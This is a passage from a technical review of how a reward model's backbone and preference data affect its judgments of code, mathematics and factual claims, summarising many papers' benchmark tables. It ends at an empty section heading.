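*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports PPO results for four policies and five existing reward models from four families. The table shows the change in each policy's average score across 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model (backbone family) | InternLM3 8B policy | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy | Qwen2.5 32B policy |
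|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward 7B (InternLM) | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B (InternLM) | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (Llama) | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B (Gemma) | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| WorldPM 72B (Qwen) | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |

Both InternLM reward models helped the InternLM policy most, as a lineage effect would predict. But the Llama-based reward model helped a Qwen policy more than the Llama policy, and the Qwen-based one helped InternLM most. The reward models learned from different preference data, so their results are hard to compare with one another, but policies from the same family as a given reward model had no general advantage. A close match in post-training may matter in some set-ups, but a reward model from another family can train a policy well.

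A close match could also be a disadvantage. A policy and a reward model with the same pretraining probably lack many of the same facts, so the reward model may miss errors that the policy tends to make. The experiment by Krumdick and colleagues makes this plausible, since most of their judges graded badly on questions they could not answer themselves. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own backbone's family, though this is a different effect from missing the same errors.

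Direct evidence on shared blind spots is scarce. If a reward model from another family corrected gaps in a policy's knowledge, the policy's scores on knowledge benchmarks might rise. In the same PPO experiments, the Llama policy's knowledge score started at 49.4 and ended at 49.4 with the Llama-based reward model, 50.0 with the Gemma-based one and 49.7 with the Qwen-based one. The two InternLM reward models lowered it to 46.4 and 45.1. These scores are a weak test of the idea because reinforcement learning on general prompts may teach a policy few facts even when its reward model can distinguish them from errors. A better experiment would take two reward models with similar overall accuracy, one from the policy's family and one from another, and compare how many of the policy's own factual errors each detects.

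## Judging code and mathematics

A computer can check many programs and mathematical answers, so researchers can label preference pairs in these subjects without relying on human opinion. Several developers also publish backbones that they trained further on code or mathematics. The effect of pretraining should therefore be easier to see here than in chat, but almost all the evidence comes from comparing backbones that differ in more than their training data.

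### Working code and plausible code

This Python function looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it searches:

```python
def find(items, target):
    lo, hi = 0, len(items) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
            return mid
        if items[mid] < target:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
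    return -1
```

If the third line reads `lo < hi` instead, the function still finds 5 in [3, 5, 8] but reports that 3 and 8 are missing, because the loop stops before checking the last remaining position. The two versions have the same variable names and layout and differ by one character.

A reward model can't learn to penalise `lo < hi` everywhere, because the condition is correct in another common version of the function, where `hi` starts at `len(items)` and later moves to `mid`. Whether the third line is right depends on other lines, so the final hidden state has to reflect which values `lo` and `hi` can take and whether the loop reaches every position. Working that out requires something like running the program. Predicting the next token of a search function requires some of the same knowledge, since `<=` becomes more likely after `len(items) - 1`. A backbone pretrained on a lot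 of code may therefore already represent this kind of error.

### One recipe, two backbones

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to judge programs without running them, using pairs of programs that the team had run and labelled beforehand. GPT-4o-mini rewrote existing programming questions and proposed about 20 tests for each. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of Alibaba's code models, then wrote a solution to each question, and the team dropped every test that the solution failed. That left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.

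For each question they sampled 16 programs and paired them by the share of tests passed. The better program had to pass more than 80% of the tests and lead the other by more than 40 percentage points. The worse one had to pass at least one test, because programs that pass none often fail because of a typo or a missing package. This gave about 300,000 pairs.

The team trained one reward model from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and another from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and had each choose the best of 16 programs. They also tried three general reward models on Llama's programs. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on nine test sets.

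| How the program was chosen | Llama 3.1 8B's programs | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's programs |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 40.9 | 55.2 |
| Reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, code pairs | 41.6 | 54.0 |
| Reward model from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, code pairs | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| InternLM2 reward model, general pairs | 37.3 | – |
| Skywork reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, general pairs | 41.1 | – |
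| Skywork reward model from Gemma 2 27B, general pairs | 42.5 | – |

The Llama-based reward model barely improved on Llama's single answer, and on Qwen's programs it did worse than no selection. It still beat a random choice among Llama's samples, which would have scored only 31 to 36 (the paper gives two figures). Zeng and colleagues say the Qwen-based model did better because Qwen2.5-Coder's pretraining included far more code. The Skywork results give this explanation some support. Skywork's smaller reward model also started from Llama 3.1 8B, and replacing its general pairs with code pairs added only half a point, while changing the backbone added 6.1 points.

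However, the training data changed along with the backbone, because the recipe samples programs from the reward model's own backbone. Llama is the weaker programmer, so fewer of its programs would pass 80% of the tests, and it probably supplied fewer pairs, or pairs from easier questions. A larger Qwen model also filtered the tests, which may have made the labels fit Qwen's interpretation of the questions. The Llama-based model did have an advantage when judging Llama's programs, since it had trained on programs of that kind, but it still did worse than the Qwen-based model.

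Qwen2.5-Coder was also post-trained on code, so this backbone comparison has more confounds than usual. Label quality had a smaller effect than the combined change of backbone and pairs. Removing bad tests raised the Qwen-based model's score on Llama's programs from 45.2 to 47.7.

A cleaner experiment would train Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder on the same set of pairs. In *MATCH*, Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) did something similar with much smaller models. Their scorer turns a task description and a program into vectors and measures their similarity. They produced the program's vector with either CodeBERT, which was pretrained on several programming languages, or versions of it specialised in a single language.

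The rank correlation between the score and whether the program worked was higher with the specialised versions than with the general CodeBERT: 0.70 against 0.58 in Java, 0.70 against 0.66 in Python, 0.69 against 0.64 in C++, and 0.63 against 0.62 in JavaScript. But the team kept the specialised versions frozen and trained the general one, so this wasn't a pure test of pretraining either. When they changed the layer that connects the two vectors, the advantage shrank to 0.04 or less in every language. The general CodeBERT did better on developers' ratings of how useful a program was, at 0.73 against 0.68. Extra pretraining on a language seems to have helped a little with judging correctness and not at all with matching developers' ratings.

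### Correctness, speed, readability and security

Most tests of code reward models measure only whether the model can tell which of two short Python programs works. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of responses in eight programming languages, covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Some pairs come from programming contests and earlier datasets. The rest come from accepted single-file changes on GitHub. Several language models had to agree on the purpose of each change, and a model wrote an instruction that the code could plausibly answer. The version after the change counts as the better response.

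The benchmark casts some doubt on the idea that Llama saw too little code to judge it. On correctness, Zeng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based model ranked 82.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.6% for the reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from the untuned Llama 3.1 8B on general preferences. Most of these pairs compare programs that people wrote, whereas best-of-16 requires picking the best of 16 attempts by one model. Still, a reward model built on Llama can evidently judge code fairly well.

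Paul and colleagues also trained their own reward models, called Themis-RM, from Qwen3 backbones of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used 110,000 general pairs and then more than 350,000 code pairs covering all five criteria. Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 series has Qwen3 backbones too, so the two series can be compared at equal size:

| Qwen3 backbone | Correctness, Skywork | Correctness, Themis | Speed, Skywork | Speed, Themis | Security, Skywork | Security, Themis |
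|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 78.5 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 80.0 | 66.2 | 87.7 |
| 1.7B | 82.4 | 82.8 | 64.2 | 81.9 | 70.3 | 89.0 |
| 4B | 86.4 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 92.9 |
| 8B | 87.3 | 91.8 | 64.6 | 83.7 | 75.0 | 93.3 |

For correctness, a larger backbone helped more than different preference data. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters added 8.7 points with Skywork's data and 14.8 with the Themis data, while changing the data at 8 billion parameters added 4.5. For speed and security, changing the data helped more. The smallest Themis model judged security better than Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, which had trained on 26 million pairs. Qwen3's hidden states evidently contain much information about speed and security that the reward head doesn't learn to use from Skywork's preference data.

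An experiment with a single backbone supports the same conclusion. Paul and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the preference pairs for one criterion at a time. With only correctness pairs, it scored 90.3 on correctness, 62.3 on readability and 75.6 on security, while with only security pairs it scored 87.3 on security. Because the backbone and training method stayed the same, this is causal evidence about the effect of preference data, but not of pretraining.

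The Themis models' scores may overstate their ability. Most of the security and readability test pairs were collected from GitHub by the same procedure as the training pairs, although from other repositories and later years. A security fix usually adds a check, for example, so a reward model could get some of these pairs right by preferring code with more checks. The Themis models can also take a prompt that names the criterion, but this explains little of their lead, since training without such prompts lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average only from 89.8 to 87.9.

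Reward models that write out their reasoning did badly. One built on Qwen3 8B ranked only 52.9% of the correctness pairs in the right order. Paul and colleagues attribute this partly to the scores such models write, which are too coarse to reflect small differences between two programs.

The next table shows the results by programming language, with percentages rounded down. The last three columns show versions of the 8-billion-parameter Themis model trained on 50,000 code pairs in all eight languages, in Python only, or in Java only.

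| Language | Share of pairs that test speed | Skywork 8B | Themis 8B | 50,000 pairs, all languages | Python only | Java only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1% | 84 | 90 | 84 | 72 | 80 |
| C# | 11% | 79 | 90 | 82 | 69 | 78 |
| C++ | 32% | 77 | 88 | 83 | 69 | 79 |
| Go | 2% | 81 | 91 | 87 | 72 | 75 |
| Java | 4% | 84 | 92 | 87 | 73 | 87 |
| JavaScript | 4% | 79 | 89 | 83 | 83 | 82 |
| Python | 26% | 77 | 88 | 85 | 86 | 81 |
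| Ruby | 5% | 79 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 79 |

Skywork's model scored lowest on Python and C++. The mix of criteria probably explains these low scores better than the languages do, because Python and C++ have by far the largest shares of pairs judged on speed, the criterion on which the model is weakest. Scarce code in the corpus is unlikely to explain the Python score, since Python is among the most common languages in public code.

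Preference training on one language carried over unevenly to others. The Python-only model did nearly as well on JavaScript and Ruby, which are dynamically typed like Python, but much worse on C, C++, C#, Go and Java, which are statically typed. The Java-only model did better on most of the statically typed group. Qwen3's pretraining data surely included plenty of each language, so these languages were new only to the preference training.

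The Python-only model also did worse than Skywork's on C, C#, C++, Go and Java, even though both started from Qwen3 8B. The backbone must therefore have held usable knowledge of those languages that training on Python pairs didn't make use of. For common programming languages, weak scores seem to come more from gaps in the preference data than from gaps in the pretraining corpus. The benchmark covers eight widely used languages, so it doesn't test whether this holds for rare ones. In a language such as COBOL or Verilog, gaps in the backbone's knowledge may well matter more.

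### Backbones that specialise in mathematics

Process reward models need a label for every step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues published an early dataset of such labels, PRM800K, in 2023. People marked each step of model-written solutions to problems from the MATH dataset as correct or not. Some of the first process reward models trained on PRM800K used very small, general-purpose backbones. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023), for example, used versions of DeBERTa with 300 million parameters. More recent process reward models often start from backbones with extra pretraining on mathematics.

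*R-PRM* (2025) includes results for two reward models trained on PRM800K, one built on Llemma 7B and the other on Qwen2.5-Math 7B. For each problem in six test sets, each reward model picked the solution it rated highest from eight written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's single answers averaged 41.0% correct. The Llemma-based reward model raised this to 43.9% and the Qwen-based one to about 47%. (The paper gives 47.7%, but its six scores average 47.0%.) Taking the most common final answer among the eight, without a reward model, reached 48.0%.

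Both backbones were specialised for mathematics, so the gap of about three points doesn't show how much a general backbone would lose. Two of the test sets are also tiny. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, the Qwen-based model led by one problem.

The choice of step labels can matter more than that. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports three models that apparently started from Qwen2-Math 1.5B. The one trained on PRM800K scored 41.1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the mistakes in a solution. The one trained on the paper's own 50,000 examples scored 35.5, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd, an automatically labelled set, scored 26.6. The paper attributes a rival model's lead of under one point to its newer backbone, Qwen2.5-Math, but that model was also trained on different labels.

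*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found something similar with Qwen2.5-Math 7B. In best-of-8 sampling, a model trained on Math-Shepherd averaged 64.3% and one trained on the team's own labels averaged 67.6%. A backbone ten times larger raised the second average only to 69.3%. More than half of that gain came from one of the seven test sets, whose science and mathematics questions depend heavily on stored knowledge. The larger backbone may have helped most where the reward model needed facts, as on RewardBench 2.

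None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the extra mathematical pretraining. Doing so would require training a general backbone and its mathematics-specialised version, such as Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, on the same step labels. The best evidence that pretraining matters here is still the untuned Qwen backbone's lead over Llama in mathematics on RewardBench 2, which is indirect.

Skill at judging mathematics partly carries over to judging code. In Paul and colleagues' tests, a 72-billion-parameter mathematics reward model from Nvidia ranked 84.8% of the correctness pairs properly, but only 53% to 62% of the pairs for the other four criteria. The skill that carries over is therefore probably the ability to follow a chain of steps and notice where it goes wrong.

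*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found an effect in the other direction. A reward model trained only on pairs of programs scored 79.9 on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, compared with 75.0 for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model. Its safety score almost exactly matched Skywork's (96.4 and 96.5), though training on programs is unlikely to have taught it to judge safety. It may therefore have started from Skywork's reward model instead of an ordinary Qwen3 model. In that case, the code pairs improved a reward model that could already judge some mathematics.

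### What execution and answer checking can replace

When a program has good tests, a developer can reward the policy for passing them instead of using a reward model, so the backbone's knowledge of code has no effect on the reward. In mathematics, comparing the final answer with a known one can also replace the reward model. This leaves the question of how much of a judge's work such checks can replace.

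Zhu and colleagues compared tests and reward models as sources of reward in reinforcement learning. They used different rewards to train two Qwen3 policies on 24,000 contest problems with reliable tests. The table shows the average percentage of correct solutions on four coding benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3 8B policy | Qwen3 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 31.8 |
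| Passing all tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues' 7B reward model | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 38.6 | 43.4 |

CodeScaler did better than the tests. It was trained on pairs of programs that a Qwen3 8B policy wrote during earlier reinforcement learning. In each pair, one program passed every test and the other failed at least one. Zhu and colleagues think CodeScaler's finer scores explain the gain. Their algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the policy can't learn anything from the tests, but a reward model still ranks some failures above others.

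But CodeScaler learned to judge correctness from test results on the same problems, so tests were still needed to train it. Their quality also mattered. When the team trained the reward model on programs labelled by machine-written tests, the resulting policy solved 11.6% of problems from the contest site Codeforces, compared with 16.0% when the tests were reliable. Once trained, though, CodeScaler could score answers to problems that had no tests. Adding 20,000 such problems raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average from 38.6 to 39.6.

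Skywork's model and CodeScaler have Qwen3 backbones of the same size and rank the correctness pairs in *Themis* almost equally well (87.3% and 87.4%), but CodeScaler worked much better as a reward for reinforcement learning. Part of its advantage came from a check that gives zero reward to code with invalid syntax. Adding that check to Skywork's model raised its policy's score on one benchmark from 18.5 to 20.7, while CodeScaler's policy scored 24.8. The rest of the advantage may come from CodeScaler being harder to fool. When Paul and colleagues also tested reward models on programs edited to fool a judge, Skywork's model chose the correct program about 57% of the time, compared with 72% to 75% for CodeScaler. Because the two models have such similar backbones, preference data probably accounts for most of the difference.

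Rewarding code only for valid syntax works poorly. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), this reward lowered the score of DiffuCoder, a model that doesn't write strictly from left to right, from 65.2% to 49.4% on a set of short Python problems. Static checking, which analyses a program without running it, worked much better, almost as well as running the tests.

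All of this needs code that runs by itself. Paul and colleagues point out that most real code depends on other files and libraries, and that tests written by language models are often wrong. Many requests also have no precise test. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,700 conversations in which people ran programs from two models, including web pages, games and diagrams, and compared them. They then asked language models to predict people's votes, with a tie as a third option.

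When the judges also saw the results of running the code, such as screenshots, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 58.7% to 66.2%. InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, so some judges can't use this evidence well. These were prompted chat models, but reward models might benefit in the same way. With the results available, a judge doesn't have to predict what the program does, but it still has to decide which result is better.

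Checking mathematical answers also takes some judgement, because one answer can be written in many forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested a popular rule-based checker on 168 cases chosen because it had disagreed with a language model. The checker was right in only 10 of them, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, was right in 160. The sample was deliberately hard on the checker, which does far better on ordinary numerical answers. But for equations and other complicated answers, a developer may need a model as the checker, and that model's pretraining matters again. Its task is still easier than a reward model's, because it only has to recognise whether two expressions are equal.

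A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and a proof has no final answer to compare. Software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but it can't check whether the proof is clear or would teach a reader anything. Most proofs in textbooks and chat answers are informal, and judging them still takes a person or a model that can follow the argument.

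Readability and much of security also have to be assessed by a learned judge. Security scanners look for known patterns and, as Paul and colleagues note, miss weaknesses that depend on how the rest of a system works. On their benchmark, the right preference data helped a great deal with judging readability and security, while a larger backbone helped less. A developer who has good tests for correctness may therefore gain more from collecting preference pairs about readability and security than from looking for a backbone trained on more code.

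## Judging factual accuracy and specialist content

A false statement can read exactly like a true one, so it may not be visible in the answer the way clumsy style is. Some facts, such as when a village hall opened, also can't be checked by calculation, as a program can be checked by running it. A reward model can penalise a false statement only if its backbone learned the fact in pretraining or learned other facts that imply it, or if someone supplies the fact along with the answer. Most experiments on this use chat models prompted to act as judges, and hardly any vary the pretraining corpus, so conclusions about reward models and their corpora are mostly inferences.

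### One wrong date

Suppose two answers about the first Moon landing are identical, except that one gives the year as 1969 and the other as 1968. Web text links the landing with 1969 so often that the reward model's pretrained backbone almost certainly stored the year, so the reward model can identify the correct answer. If it scores the correct answer two points higher, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer an 88% chance of being the better one.

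Now suppose two answers disagree about when a village hall opened. One correctly says 1887 and the other says 1889. If the pretraining corpus never mentioned the hall and the answers contain no clue to the date, the difference between their scores is unrelated to which one is correct, and over many such pairs the reward model would be right about half the time. If both answers add that the hall opened in the year of Queen Victoria's Golden Jubilee, a reward model whose backbone learned the date of the jubilee can use it to reject 1889. Without a clue like that, a person or a search tool has to look up the date.

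Preference pairs about other halls may affect how the reward model guesses, though they won't supply this hall's date. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) describes reward models that predict whether an answer to an exam or trivia question is correct. On unfamiliar questions, their predictions depended on the rewards given to unfamiliar answers in their training data. If only a fifth of those answers were correct, such a model might score both dates for the hall at about 0.2, and if four-fifths were correct, at about 0.8. Low scores would discourage a policy from stating obscure truths, while high scores would encourage it to make claims it has no basis for. A Bradley–Terry model would instead score the two answers on whatever other differences they have, such as length.

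The people who label preference data have the same difficulty. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) planted errors in one answer in each pair of long factual answers and asked three people which was better. The annotators called 18% of the pairs ties. When they chose an answer, they picked the accurate one 77% of the time.

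### Should the reward model know what the policy knows?

When Meta built the Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it started their reward models from chat model checkpoints so that both would have the same knowledge. It warned that a mismatch in knowledge could favour hallucinations (confident false statements). Stanford lecture slides repeat this advice but don't specify whether to start from the pretrained, fine-tuned or fully post-trained checkpoint.

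A mismatch could do harm in either direction. If the policy has learned more facts than the reward model, the reward model can't tell the policy's true but obscure statements from inventions and may reward both. If the reward model has learned more, it may reward facts that the policy could only have guessed, which trains the policy to guess. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) found something similar in ordinary fine-tuning, with no reward model involved. Small models trained on text from larger models gave more wrong answers to new questions.

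Yue and Vance (2026) ran a more direct test in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They used reinforcement learning to teach two policies to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Some graders had the correct answers, some relied on their own knowledge, and one used only the policy's own answers. To build that last grader, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy before reinforcement learning. If at least 20 agreed, the grader treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know".

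The table shows results for policies trained on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. The score, from 0 to 100, is the reward that each policy would earn on new questions from a grader who knew the truth. The last two columns show how often the trained policy refused to name a former state's capital, such as Yugoslavia's, that it had named correctly before training.

| Grader | Score, Qwen2.5 7B | Score, Llama 3.1 8B | Capitals refused, Qwen | Capitals refused, Llama |
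|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's own majority answer | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, lenient | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, strict | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

Training with graders that had far more information than the policy did not make the policy hallucinate. Llama gave 11 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the answer key, compared with 18 after training with the lenient Qwen judge. The option to say "I don't know" may have mattered, since a policy that gets no reward for that answer is more likely to guess.

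The graders' extra knowledge also helped little. Training with the graders corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions than training on the policy's own majority answers. Yue and Vance explain that a reward can only reinforce answers the policy already gives, and that the policy must answer new questions without the grader.

Grading by majority answer follows Meta's advice as closely as possible, because the grader has exactly the same knowledge as the policy. Over six combinations of policy and dataset, it scored on average only 0.2 points below grading with the answer key. Matching the grader's knowledge to the policy's therefore seems to be a good way to teach a policy when to abstain. It worked worst for Qwen on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points below the answer key because Qwen was overconfident. Even when 29 of Qwen's 32 samples agreed, the shared answer was right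 only about half the time, so a threshold of 20 rewarded many of its mistakes.

Krumdick and colleagues found the same weakness in prompted judges. On average, the judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written the answers themselves, especially if they had no reference answer or had written the reference too. A reward model that starts from the policy's weights may likewise accept the policy's wrong answers more often.

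### Errors that judges from different families share

Choosing a reward model from another family would help only if the two families made different mistakes. Yue and Vance's results on the capitals of former states suggest that they often don't. A judge strict enough to teach a model to abstain has to reject many answers, and their strict Qwen judge accepted an answer only if it put the probability that the answer was correct above 0.98. It gave "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic 0.96, so it rejected that answer. The 750 questions used to train Llama included 12 about capitals of former states that Llama already knew, and the judge rejected 11 of its answers to them. After training, Llama refused to answer nearly all questions about such capitals, although it still gave the right capital 94% of the time when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

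The researchers then set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and kept a less strict judge's verdicts on the rest. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals it had known when they accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when they rejected all 12. This is causal evidence that a few consistent grading errors can affect how a model responds to a whole category of questions.

Similar judges from three other labs made many of the same mistakes. When one of the four rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges still led Llama and Qwen to refuse most questions in the category. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar overlap on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against written criteria. On 92 items that one judge got wrong, three language models gave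 the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

Overlapping pretraining corpora could explain these shared errors, but neither experiment tests this. Rome and Belgrade are common in web text, so missing facts probably didn't cause the errors. The questions themselves may have caused them, because a state that no longer exists has no capital today.

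### Grading questions that the judge cannot answer

In the earlier results from Krumdick and colleagues, judges graded answers one at a time. The judges also compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, which is closer to what a reward model does. The table shows their agreement with human experts in the study's 2026 revision, again measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, human-written reference |
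|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Pairs are easier to grade than single answers, because a different model wrote each answer and the better one often looks better in other ways. Even so, Phi 4 did no better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly, and the other judges did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly than on those they could answer.

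Krumdick and colleagues also tested the five reward models that scored highest on RewardBench. None did as well as even the weakest judge that was given a human-written reference. Some did only about as well as simple measures of how closely each answer's wording matched the expert's. The researchers did not check which questions the reward models' backbones could answer. That check would show directly whether reward models make more errors on questions their backbones can't answer.

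### Rare facts and recent facts

No published experiment seems to relate a reward model's accuracy to how often each fact appears in its backbone's corpus. Reward models with larger backbones score higher on factuality in RewardBench 2, which could be because smaller models have more trouble with rare facts, but larger models are also better at much else. Because Olmo 3's corpus is public, someone could test this directly by counting the documents that state each fact, training a reward model from Olmo 3 on the usual preference data, and comparing its accuracy on common and rare facts.

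In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges would follow a reference answer that contradicted what they had learned. They gave judges a question, a reference answer and a response, and told them to mark the response by the reference alone. When the reference was replaced with a wrong name, the judges often relied on their own knowledge and rejected responses that matched the new reference.

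They did this more often when the new name was famous. For a question about a goalkeeper, one replacement was Elizabeth II and another was the little-known Izumi Iimura. Judges had presumably learned enough about the Queen to rule her out, but not enough about Iimura. Lee and colleagues measured fame by Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough proxy for how often a name appears in a corpus.

The judges also overrode references less on questions whose answers change quickly than on those about stable facts. That is encouraging for news, where a judge may well accept an up-to-date reference. But the questions were labeled by how fast their answers tend to change, and the experiment did not compare events before and after each judge's training data ended.

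A reward model can be less accurate on facts that changed after its pretraining corpus was collected than on facts the corpus never contained. On unknown facts, it does about as well as chance. But if a town has elected a new mayor since the corpus was collected, the corpus may name the old one thousands of times, and the reward model could consistently score the outdated answer higher. Longpre and colleagues' experiments with older corpora suggest that training on new preference pairs would only partly correct this.

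### Medicine, law, finance and science

As with mathematics, no study seems to compare a general backbone with its specialist version on the same labelled answers in medicine, law, finance or science. A backbone with extra training on medical text seems an obvious starting point for a medical reward model, but the closest causal evidence is still Rathi and Radford's work on filtering out medical text.

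*MedPRMBench* (2026) comes close, but all its backbones are general ones. It trains process reward models from three of them on the same 6,870 medical questions. The models built on Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.6, 86.4 and 87.2 on the medical test. On ProcessBench, which covers mathematics, they scored 55.3, 50.7 and 25.2. The choice of backbone therefore made far more difference in mathematics than in medicine, the subject of the training data. The medical test may be too easy to reveal differences in knowledge, though, because its errors were inserted deliberately and may resemble those in the training set. Each result also comes from a single run.

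*Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) uses four models to reward each step of a policy's reasoning about medical questions with images. GPT-5-mini, a general model, gave the best average results, ahead of the medical models MedGemma-27B and Med-PRM. But the four models differ in size and training, and Med-PRM does not receive the images, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of medical pretraining.

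The best-controlled result in these fields concerns preference data alone. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) further trained RM-R1, a generative reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B, on 27,000 preference pairs about Wikipedia topics, science and medicine. The model's accuracy on new pairs of the same kind rose from 54% to 68%. Because the backbone stayed the same, the gain measures the effect of the added pairs, not of specialist pretraining.

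In law and finance, researchers have tested only general judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board, and a language model's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. Many of Krumdick and colleagues' questions came from finance professionals, but their judges had no special training in finance. A comparison between general and specially trained judges is also missing in medicine, but researchers could make one with *Med-RewardBench* (2025), which has 1,026 cases with images and expert labels.

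### Supplying the facts at judging time

The main alternative to a more knowledgeable backbone is to give the reward model the facts when it scores an answer. These can come from a reference answer, a retrieved document or a search that the model runs itself.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give an example in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant with three retrieved passages replied that the passages didn't give a cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the passages too, the judge found the price range in the first one and flagged the error.

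Kumar and colleagues tested how well three judges could tell whether claims were consistent with a source text, with and without access to that text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag. The weakest judge with the source scored much higher than the best judge without it, even though the judges' prices differed at least tenfold.

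Findeis and colleagues built a judge that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each by web search. Hu and colleagues trained a reward model, OpenReward, to select which search tools to call before choosing between two answers. The table shows accuracy in percent, and only figures within a row are comparable.

| Test | Judge or reward model | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
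| Claims against a source, Kumar and colleagues | Three judges | 56.5–58.7 | 77.5–79.5 |
| Long factual answers, Findeis and colleagues | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual answers, Findeis and colleagues | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78 | 80 |
| Wikipedia, science and medicine, Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 54.1 | 62.8 |
| Wikipedia, science and medicine, Hu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3 | 63.2 |
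| Wikipedia, science and medicine, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the 27,000 pairs | 68.0 | 91.3 |

Part of the gain from search may come from making the judge work more carefully. In Findeis and colleagues' test, the detailed prompt instructed GPT-4o to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. This prompt raised accuracy by 15 points without search, and adding search raised it by only two more.

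There is also reason for some caution about OpenReward's 91%. To make each pair, Hu and colleagues had a language model answer a question with and without a relevant document. They labelled the answer written with the document as better, without checking which was more accurate. A reward model that finds the same document has something close to an answer key, and it can also learn how answers based on documents tend to read. Without tools, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the answer labelled as better in only 33% to 44% of the medical pairs. Random guessing would give about 50%, so either these models preferred something about the other answers or some labels were wrong. On RewardBench, where few questions call for a search, OpenReward scored 77.7%, slightly below the 78.5% of a rival without tools.

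A judge may need much less from pretraining when it is given the evidence. Kumar and colleagues tried a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another. Given the source, it found 92.7% of the errors in one test, compared with 91.5% for a language-model judge. It did little better than chance on summaries, where the wording differs more from the source. Pretraining therefore still matters for reading the evidence, even when the judge doesn't need to have stored the facts.

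### What retrieval cannot fix

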